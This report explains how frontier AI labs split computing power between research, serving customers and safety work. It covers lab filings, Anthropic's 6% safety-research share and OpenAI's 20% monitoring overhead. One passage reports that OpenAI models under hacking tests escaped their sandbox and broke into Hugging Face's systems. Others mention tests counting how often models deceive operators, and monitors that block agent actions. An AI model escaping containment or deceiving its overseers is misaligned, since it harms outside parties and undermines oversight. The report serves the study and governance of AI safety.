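# How AI labs divide their computing power, and whether safety oversight should see it

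## What is compute allocation, and why might it matter for safety?

Compute allocation is how an AI company divides its compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, among different uses over a stated period. Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable models, want these chips for three broad purposes: to develop stronger models, to serve the people who use existing ones, and to make models less likely to cause harm. Labs have mostly kept the split private. In 2026, several researchers and one lab, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed ways for the public to see it.

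Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Compute is also the company's largest operating expense, according to its share prospectus, as reported by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

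People count compute in dollars, in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in arithmetic operations. Labs use several generations and makes of chip at once, so their chip-hours aren't directly comparable. The usual solution is to convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, does this in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by dividing each chip's on-paper speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. An Amazon Trainium2 then counts as about two thirds of an H100, and each Nvidia GB200 as about two and a half. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The unit is rough because on-paper speed ignores differences in memory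 and in how well the software keeps each chip busy.

### What a lab does with its chips

The basic technical distinction is between training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well on a body of data or a set of tasks. Inference is running the trained model. Processing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, because training adds a backward calculation that takes about twice as much computation as the forward one.

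The final training run produces the model that a lab releases. Before that, researchers run experiments to test new algorithms or mixes of data, usually on a smaller scale, and keep what works. They also use chips to generate and filter training data. All of this is capability research when its purpose is a more capable model.

External inference serves customers, whether through a chat window, a coding tool or a direct connection to their own software, while internal inference serves the lab itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for reporting and limiting research compute, includes in internal inference the lab's evaluations of its models, its own coding agents, and the "rollouts" of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times so that training can reward the better attempts. Because rollouts are a form of inference used for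 training, a lab that reported only "training" and "inference" could count much of its capability research as inference. External inference can also contribute to training, since a lab can train its next model on some of its customers' exchanges with the current one. The proposal gives the external inference used this way its own label.

Safety research uses chips in much the same way as capability research does. A team might train a model with a hidden flaw to see whether an audit finds it, or run a model through thousands of staged situations and count how often it deceives its operator. People disagree about which work counts as safety research. Dean and Larsen classify any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, and call the rest "non-capabilities R&D". Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for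 the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy to classify all work perfectly, and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that does advance capabilities. A safety team using its own definition would probably count more work as safety research than either pair would.

Safeguard compute is separate from compute for safety research. It runs the classifiers and monitors that check deployed models for misuse or misbehaviour. A lab needs more of it as traffic grows, whether or not the lab is researching how to make its next model safer.

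Finally, some chips are idle. Some are "hot spares" that labs keep ready to replace chips that fail, some are in machines that are down, and some are in new racks that have not yet been used.

### Why the uses compete

A chip running a safety experiment cannot serve customers or test a new training method at the same time, and labs seldom have chips to spare. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered the company's shares for public sale in October, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" divided between research and model development, customers, and internal needs. It adds that demand for compute has historically exceeded the available capacity. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, takes both statements as evidence that chips freed from research could go straight to serving customers.

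Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that Forlini describes as assigning jobs to four makes of chip across several cloud providers. When Anthropic (2026) announced a purchase of several gigawatts of Google's chips in April, it said they would both power its frontier models and meet customer demand. Some companies also have to weigh renting chips out. SpaceX trains its own Grok models at its Colossus data centres and leases part of the capacity there to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

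Labs can also substitute one use of compute for another. A lab can often get answers of the same quality by using more compute either to train a model or each time the model runs. In an example from Epoch AI, a lab uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it. If ten times as much training allows a tenth as much inference, the lab can use 10 units for each instead, which cuts the total from 101 units to 20 with no loss to users. So a fall in the share of compute used to serve customers need not mean worse service. The calculation leaves out the experiments behind the model.

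A lab has limited freedom to move its compute between uses. The registration statement warns that if Anthropic's needs change, it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to them. Gan gives the example of hardware built for training once the training is over. Epoch AI notes that a developer may also lack operational control over chips that serve its customers through other companies' clouds, and so be unable to switch them to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude this way, and Epoch AI estimates that this used roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. A lab's total compute is even slower to change, because labs commit to capacity years ahead. Forlini reports that Anthropic's commitments total between $542 billion and $567 billion, with some contracts lasting as long as twenty years.

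### A lab with 100,000 chips

Suppose a lab has 100,000 identical chips, all of them busy and all of them movable. It gives 50,000 to capability research, 5,000 to safety research and 45,000 to customers. (Gan uses the same percentages as the starting point of his model.) The lab now decides to double its safety research. The extra 5,000 chips have to come from somewhere:

| Who gives up the chips | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
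|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 50,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| Capability research | 45,000 (down 10%) | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Customers | 50,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 (down 11%) |
| Both, in proportion | 47,368 (down 5.3%) | 10,000 | 42,632 (down 5.3%) |

Safety research uses so little compute that doubling it would take at most about a tenth of the chips used for either capability research or serving customers. The effect of losing those chips is less clear. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so losing 10% of its chips would slow the work by about 5%. If serving customers lost 11% of its chips, customers might get tighter usage limits, slower answers or a smaller model. Doubling the compute for safety research would not necessarily double its results, because the same diminishing returns may apply and the lab also needs people with experiments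 worth running.

A growing lab could instead give safety research the next 5,000 chips it receives. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, which is about how fast Josh You finds Anthropic's compute spending to be rising. At that rate, the 5,000 chips would arrive in about thirteen days. Capability research and customers would keep the compute they already had and give up about two weeks of growth.

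A percentage can easily mislead if the report doesn't say what it is a percentage of. In this example, the original 5,000 chips are 5% of all the lab's compute but 9% of its R&D compute, which is the 55,000 chips that do research of either kind. A reader who compared one lab's 5% with another's 9% might see a difference in effort where none exists.

The numerator can also change, depending on what the lab counts as safety. Suppose 4,000 of the customer chips run misuse monitors. If the lab counts those chips as safety, its safety share of all compute rises from 5% to 9%, even though every chip is doing the same work as before. This 9% happens to match the research figure above but measures something different.

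As a lab grows, its safety team can gain compute while its share of the total falls. If the fleet doubles to 200,000 chips and safety research goes from 5,000 to 8,000, the safety team has 60% more compute, but its share drops from 5% to 4%. The lab's press officer could cite the first figure and a critic the second. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% for safety applied to the compute the company had secured by then. A pledge of 20% of everything it would later acquire would have been much larger.

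The safety team's share also depends on the unit used to measure it. If, instead of all the chips being identical, the safety team has 5,000 older H100s while everyone else works on GB200s, the team still holds 5% of the chips but has 2% of the computing power at Epoch AI's conversion rate.

Even what counts toward a lab's total compute is open to argument. Epoch AI finds that including or excluding the models that cloud companies host can shift an estimate of OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute by 10 to 25%, and it is unclear how much of Google DeepMind's work supports Google's ordinary business. For the cost of building a single model, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting everything a project spent upstream of the final system, including experiments and discarded attempts as well as the final training run. That rule works for a single model, but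 a breakdown of a whole lab's compute must also account for customers, safeguards and idle chips. It must cover a fixed period too, because the split in the middle of a final training run may be very different from the split two weeks later.

### Why outsiders might want to see the split

People who want the split made visible give three main reasons.

One reason compute allocation matters is that it reveals priorities that public statements do not. A lab can publish a page about its commitment to safety at almost no cost, but 5,000 chips used for safety research earn no revenue and train no new model. Outsiders can rarely compare a lab's statements with its compute use. As Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts it, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." The company proposes measuring compute allocation, the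 share of AI research that AI performs, and the oversight of AI agents. Its IPO filing gave investors a coarser view of its own allocation. Most of an $8.9 billion half-year compute bill went to R&D and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

The split also matters because it affects how fast capabilities grow. Much of the improvement in AI is software progress, meaning better methods and data that get more capability from the same compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) describes how researchers supply the ideas and program the experiments while R&D compute runs them, so neither is much use without the other. One formula he uses, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. With the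 same researchers and 10% less compute, progress would slow by a little under 5%, close to the result from Gan's square root.

If that is roughly right, the share of compute a lab spends on research helps show how fast AI is likely to progress, and changing that share could change the pace. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants labs to begin "pacing", or deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability arrives. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose regular, independently audited reports of how labs divide their compute, so that a lab that said it had cut its research compute could prove it. They think a limit on large training runs alone would not be enough, because researchers could keep improving their methods in the meantime and apply all the improvements at once when the next run began.

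The remaining reason is that chips are easier to count than ideas or talent. The UN's scientific advisers point out in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that compute is measurable, for instance in operations per second, and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives outside estimates of the total compute of five leading developers. Before the 2026 proposals, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) had already argued that governments could use compute to see what AI developers are doing, steer resources towards safe and beneficial uses, and enforce prohibitions. But counting a lab's chips is easier than establishing what each of them is for, and Gan notes that a cloud provider can tell training from inference more easily than anyone can tell safety research from capability research.

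## How do the leading labs divide their compute?

Outsiders learn about a lab's compute split mostly from financial documents written for other purposes. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs, published their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic's registration statement contains enough information to put limits on its split. The press has reported on OpenAI documents shown to investors, and Ed Zitron describes the company's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed much less.

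The table gives the best available figures for spending on compute, in dollars. R&D makes up about half of the spending or more in every row, although the Anthropic filing combines R&D with some other uses.

| Lab and period | R&D | Serving users | R&D share | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Outside estimate from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | About 50% | Outside estimate from press reports |
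| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% | Leaked audited accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Outside estimate from press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | – | At most 38% (paying customers) | At least 62%, counting free users and internal use | Company filing |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | At least $6.5 billion, counting free users and internal use | At most $2.4 billion (paying customers) | At least 73%, on the same basis | Company filing |
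| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Company filing |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Company filing |

### OpenAI

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September and that journalists later saw. OpenAI's costs for the year reportedly included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI must have spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the figure, which brings R&D (training and research together) to $5 billion, or 74% of the total. The share would be 69% with no spreading and 77% with a three-year spread, so the assumption has little effect. A bigger weakness is that the documents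 had to project spending for the last quarter of the year.

These numbers are consistent with OpenAI's audited accounts. According to Zitron, the accounts show a total R&D expense for 2024, which would include salaries, of $7.81 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.65 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to final training runs. It estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rent for each chip ($1.50 to $3 an hour). Those ranges put the cost of the run between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, so the one-tenth share is a rough estimate. Even the high figure would leave most of the $5 billion for other work, such as experiments at various scales, synthetic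 data and basic research.

By 2025 the balance had moved towards serving users. Epoch AI concludes from press reports that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference that year. The leaked accounts suggest a somewhat higher share for R&D. They show that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, a split of 64 to 36. Zitron believes the R&D payments were most likely for training models. But OpenAI had other suppliers, and "cost of revenue" can cover more than chips. The public evidence therefore supports an R&D share of between half and two thirds. At either end of that range, OpenAI's R&D spending rose a good deal from 2024, even though R&D's share of the total fell.

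### Anthropic

The usual figures for Anthropic's 2025 compute split come from The Information, a technology news site. It reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. Epoch AI estimated inference spending from Anthropic's expected revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%, which put the cost of providing the service at $2.7 billion. If all of that was inference compute, R&D took 60% of compute spending. Anthropic's figures were projections, but Epoch AI expected the final ones to be close because the projections dated from December 2025.

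Anthropic's registration statement, filed the following October, gives firmer totals but a less precise split. The compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, nearly four times the $2.3 billion of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Gan uses the filing's financial statements to calculate an upper limit on the share of compute spending that served paying customers. The limit is 38% for 2025 and 27% for the first half of 2026, so at least 62% and 73% went to other uses. In dollars, at most about $2.4 billion of the half-year bill went to serving paying customers and at least $6.5 billion went to everything else.

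The 2025 limit from the filing helps check the press figures. Epoch AI's figure of $2.7 billion for inference is 40% of that year's total, slightly above the limit. Part of the cost of providing the service may not have been compute.

The remaining 62% or 73% covers research and model development, including some safety work, but also the company's internal use of its models and free use of Claude, so it can't be treated as the share spent on research. Answering a free user's question takes the same sort of inference as answering a subscriber's, but only the subscriber's counts as serving a paying customer. Internal use is harder to classify, because the compute arguably belongs with capability research when an engineer has Claude write code for the next training run, but doesn't when the finance department has Claude check an invoice.

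So the rise from 62% to 73% doesn't prove that research took a growing share. If free users and internal use accounted for none of the compute in 2025 and 11% of the total in early 2026, research would have stayed at 62% throughout. That is an extreme case, but these totals don't rule it out. Anthropic itself might struggle to give a finer breakdown, since according to the filing, as Gan quotes it, the company assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

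Paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute fell even as revenue grew, because each dollar of compute spent on customers brought in far more revenue than before. The company's half-year revenue rose from $1.163 billion in 2025 to $16.286 billion in 2026. By Gan's limit, it earned nearly $7 for every dollar of compute that served a paying customer. Forlini's figure for the second quarter is a little over $2 because she divides revenue by the whole compute bill, including research.

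### MiniMax, Z.ai and the cost of catching up

MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller, and their R&D shares are higher partly because they had few customers. Z.ai took in $27 million in the first half of 2025 against $312 million of expenses. Both companies have published most of their models, which made it possible to estimate what the final training runs cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those estimates with the R&D compute spending in the companies' prospectuses.

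Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run by dividing its number of arithmetic operations by the number a chip completes in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rent. A chip never reaches its on-paper speed in practice, so they also had to assume a utilisation rate, the fraction of that speed a job achieves. They used 15% to 35% for most training, and lower rates for reinforcement learning. For example, a run of 10^25 operations on H800s at 25% utilisation needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 15% utilisation, the same run would cost $37 million. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of utilisation, price and uncertain run sizes to see how far the result could vary.

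Since a lab pays for most of the research before a release, they also matched each company's spending over twelve months to the models it released over twelve months starting a quarter later. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024.

MiniMax's 22.6% share for final runs is uncertain. About 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low, because the R&D total still includes the research behind them. Denain and Wu also give MiniMax's R&D compute as $141 million for the year to September 2025, while Epoch AI's spending breakdown gives $142 million for only the last nine months of that period. If the nine-month figure is right, R&D compute for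 the full year was larger and the share of final runs was smaller than 22.6%. Z.ai's share may be too high as well, because its R&D figure covers fees for outside computing services but leaves out its own hardware.

A smaller lab might spend proportionally more on final runs because it needs fewer experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that a lab at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and has to run experiments to learn which ones work at scale. A lab further behind can skip many of those experiments by reading the leaders' papers, hearing rumours, studying how their models behave or training on text that those models produce. Simply knowing that something is possible also helps. If this is right, a follower could match a leader's results for a fraction of what the leader spent.

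MiniMax fits the explanation. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's even though it too was behind the frontier. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide error bars on each.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

For the other large labs, Epoch AI's explorer of chip users gives estimates of total compute at the end of 2025: about 1.58 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for xAI, now part of SpaceX. These totals combine research, training and inference, and Epoch AI does not estimate how DeepMind, Meta or xAI divided theirs.

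Even DeepMind's total is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Google owned roughly 5 million at the end of 2025, more than any other company, but DeepMind shares them. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That half includes chips rented to outside customers, which DeepMind can't use, and chips that run Google's Gemini models for businesses, which count as DeepMind's inference. The other half supports both DeepMind and ordinary Google products such as recommendation systems. Nobody outside the company knows the proportions.

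Meta similarly has to divide its AI compute between frontier AI and the large AI models that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram. Outside analysts thought the Instagram models used about half of that compute in mid-2025. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg promised the new Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute", and Meta began renting chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that frontier AI's share has grown since then, but has no figure for how much.

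xAI's total is better known because most of its chips sit in two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which together held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. How many of those chips trained Grok and how many answered its users' questions is unknown. The total soon went out of date as well, because the capacity leased to Anthropic in 2026 included all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The company also planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million.

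### Why the figures are hard to compare

Accounting differences distort any comparison of OpenAI's compute spending with Anthropic's. Anthropic pays for the compute its cloud partners use to run Claude for their own customers, so that compute counts as inference in Anthropic's spending. Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models for its cloud customers, but until 2026 it paid for the compute itself and gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue, so that inference doesn't appear in OpenAI's spending.

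Counting the inference that cloud partners run can change a lab's R&D share substantially. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft may have used as much as 25% of the compute in OpenAI's own fleet for this inference, in addition to that fleet. If OpenAI split its own compute evenly in 2025, adding that much inference would cut its R&D share from 50% to 40%. Excluding the tenth of Anthropic's compute that went through other companies' clouds would raise its R&D share from 60% to 67%. Assuming OpenAI's even split, Anthropic's share is ten percentage points higher than OpenAI's by the companies' own accounting. The gap would be 20 points if both included cloud partners' inference and 17 if both excluded it.

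Spending is also a poor guide to how much computing a lab did. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's. Yet OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic ended the year with 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9. Epoch AI offers several possible reasons for the mismatch. Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, which may be cheaper than Nvidia's, and much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. The memo could also be wrong, since OpenAI was describing a competitor.

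Even a single lab can pay very different prices for similar compute. Anthropic's $9.9 billion of compute expense in the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost markedly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). If the short-term chips cost twice as much per hour, about half of the money bought only about a third of the computing. If Anthropic also used those chips mainly to serve a surge of customers, then customers' share of its spending would be larger than their share of its compute.

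H100-equivalents avoid the problem of price but miss much of what makes newer chips better at running models. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity, which H100-equivalents measure, grew 2.6-fold. A lab that runs agents on its newest chips could therefore be serving far more work than its count of H100-equivalents suggests.

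Converting a lab's resources into H100-equivalents takes some guesswork too. For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from the power capacity the company has disclosed and assumes that its mix of chips matched Nvidia's sales. As a check, Epoch also estimates the total from OpenAI's cloud spending and typical rental prices. The two estimates are close for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, they are 384,000 and 506,000, a difference of about a third.

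Finally, the shares change quickly. OpenAI's R&D share fell from about three quarters to between a half and two thirds in one year. Labs can change their split this fast because so much of their compute is new. Josh You finds that compute spending triples every year even at OpenAI, where it is growing more slowly than at Anthropic. If a lab uses 60% of its chips for R&D and then doubles its fleet in six months, giving all the new chips to R&D would raise the R&D share to 80% without taking any chips from customers. Giving them all to customers would lower the share to 30%. An annual average would hide most of such a change.

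### What a rule on final training runs would miss

At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, between 77% and 90% of R&D compute spending went to work other than final training runs. They note that when people discuss compute thresholds for AI models, they often mean only the compute used in the final training run.

Those percentages are in dollars. Final runs probably account for a higher share of arithmetic operations, because engineers tune them to keep the hardware busy, while experiments lose a good deal of chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Denain and Wu don't estimate the size of this effect, but it would have to be more than threefold for final runs to reach half of operations at either OpenAI or MiniMax. If final runs got twice as much work out of each chip-hour as other R&D did, their share would be about 18% at OpenAI and 37% at MiniMax. If they got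 three times as much, the shares would be about 24% and 47%.

These figures support the AI Futures Project's view that limiting large training runs isn't enough. If OpenAI had carried out no final training runs in 2024, it could still have spent about $4.5 billion on experiments, data and other research. A cap on the size of each run would also allow many runs below the limit. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI or Anthropic had at the end of 2025, could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at the same time.

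Thresholds on final runs can still help governments decide which new models to examine before release, since the final run produces the model people will use. They are much less useful for judging how much research a lab is doing or how fast it is progressing. For example, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year.

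## How much compute goes to safety?

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has measured and published safety's share of its research compute. On September 17, 2026, it estimated that safety research had used about 6% of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and July 20. A month earlier, OpenAI had given a different kind of figure, the extra compute it needs to monitor its riskiest work. No comparable figure is publicly known for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese labs.

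### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published its estimate days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. The company describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*) and therefore a possible tool for a slowdown. It expects its own numbers to change if the labs coordinate.

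The 6% is the compute used for safety research divided by the compute used for all AI R&D. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate because it excludes research that improves both capability and safety, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers.

The 6% safety share leaves out mixed research, which could be a large omission. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. If mixed work took 10% of Anthropic's R&D compute (an invented figure) and the company counted half of it as safety, the safety share would rise to 11%. Anthropic has not said how much mixed work it does, so outsiders can't make this correction.

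Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the 6% figure either. The company calls its measurements prototypes and acknowledges that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks. It plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams and have them monitor these figures.

The same disclosure included a figure of about 12%, and press reports disagree on what it measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven R&D's share of all R&D compute, which would make it a measure of automation, not safety. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of compute is twice as large in AI-driven R&D as in R&D overall. AI-driven R&D could then use no more than half of all R&D compute, because otherwise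 its safety work alone would exceed 6% of the total.

EconoTimes' reading seems more likely. It reports that Anthropic discussed using such measurements to reserve compute for safety and to limit the share available to AI research agents. A lab would need the 6% figure for the first use and the agents' share of R&D compute for the second. But this match is only indirect evidence, and it would be unwise to cite the 12% as a measure of safety effort.

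### From a share of research to a share of everything

The 6% is a share of research compute only. Converting it to a share of all Anthropic's compute requires multiplying it by R&D's share of the total, which the company has not published for July. The table shows the result for several plausible values of R&D's share.

| R&D's share of all compute | Safety research's share of all compute | Where the R&D share comes from |
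|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | A low assumption, since most of the bill for early 2026 went to R&D |
| 60% | 3.6% | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 |
| 68% | 4.1% | An illustrative split by Dean and Larsen |
| 73% | 4.4% | Everything except paying customers in early 2026, from Gan's limit |

A fair estimate is therefore about 4%, with a range of 3% to 4.5%. On Anthropic's definition of safety research, the share can't be above 6%, because R&D can't use more than all of the lab's compute.

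The conversion assumes that Anthropic's definition of R&D in September roughly matched the one used in the financial estimates, that a dollar bought about as much compute for research as for customers, and that the July week resembled the periods in the table. The last assumption is doubtful because Anthropic rented short-term capacity in the third quarter. If most of that capacity served customers, R&D's share of compute was lower than in the spring, and so was safety's.

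Dean and Larsen's split is a hypothetical example of what a lab might report. It gives 64% of all compute to capability research and 4% to other research, so other research gets 5.9% of R&D compute, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. They published the example two months after Anthropic's disclosure, so the match doesn't independently confirm that figure. The example also gives 4% of all compute to safeguard classifiers. If Anthropic's classifiers used that much, safety research and safeguards together would take about 8% of the company's compute, double the share for safety research alone.

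Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, or about $750 million a week. If safety research used 3% to 4.4% of that, it would have cost $23 million to $33 million a week. Spending was growing quickly, so the figure for mid-July, early in the quarter, was probably somewhat lower.

### What one week can show

Safety's share of a lab's R&D compute can change from week to week even if the safety team does the same work, because the total changes. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for R&D in one week, including 6 for safety research and 30 for a final training run. When the run ends, the lab uses those 30 units to serve customers until it starts another run. Safety research still uses 6 units, but its share of R&D has risen from 6% to 8.6%. The safety team's own use can also jump, for instance when it tests a new model shortly before release.

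Anthropic also chose which week's figure to publish, and did so two months after that week. Nothing suggests that it picked a flattering week, but readers cannot check this from a single figure. Publishing figures for a series of weeks chosen in advance would remove most of this doubt and show whether safety's share was rising or falling as the company grew. Anthropic hopes to keep publishing such data, according to IT之家.

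One week still suggests the rough size of the share. For safety research to average 20% of Anthropic's R&D compute over a year, the other 51 weeks would have to average more than three times the July figure, a much larger difference than normal variation in training runs would produce.

### OpenAI's monitoring and its pause

OpenAI described its new monitoring system in a blog post on August 18, 2026. The system monitors the company's riskiest work and adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

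OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while its staff strengthened the security of its research systems and attacked them to look for weaknesses. When the company published the post, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI was running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

Constantin attributes the slowdown to two events. In July, OpenAI models being tested for offensive hacking skills escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need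 to slow down.

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% can't be used to compare how much compute the two labs put into safety, because they measure different activities against different totals. Anthropic's figure is the share of all its R&D compute that goes to safety research, excluding classifiers. OpenAI's figure covers monitoring, which is closer to what Anthropic left out, and is a percentage of the compute used for only the work it monitors.

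A monitoring overhead of 20% can take fewer chips than a 6% share of research compute. Suppose a lab uses 50,000 chips for research, including 3,000 for safety research. It also monitors the 10,000 chips doing the riskiest work at an overhead of 20%, which takes another 2,000 chips. The lab could truthfully report that safety research gets 6% of its research compute or that monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the riskiest work. Monitoring all 50,000 research chips at the same overhead would take 10,000 chips. Converting OpenAI's overhead into a share of its compute requires knowing how much of its work the system covers.

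Anthropic also monitors its own AI agents, and has published figures on what the monitors catch but not on how much compute they use. One system checks actions before an agent carries them out. In August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家. Another reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. The monitors' compute as a percentage of the compute used for the work they check would be a much better comparison for OpenAI's 20%.

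The training pause is even harder to express as a share of compute. A lab may make itself safer by stopping a training run without using any more chips for safety. The freed chips could go to customers, other capability research or security tests, and OpenAI has not said how it used its own. A measurement like Anthropic's, taken during those two weeks, might also have shown a higher safety share only because one large use of research compute had stopped.

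### Counting papers instead

Some labs publish no compute figures, so some outsiders have studied the labs' publications instead. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke gave the titles to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then fitted a curve for each company to see how the safety share changed over time.

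Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, seemed to rise slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded that someone judging only by current output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally. But the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, and he doubted how well his measure reflected what he wanted to know.

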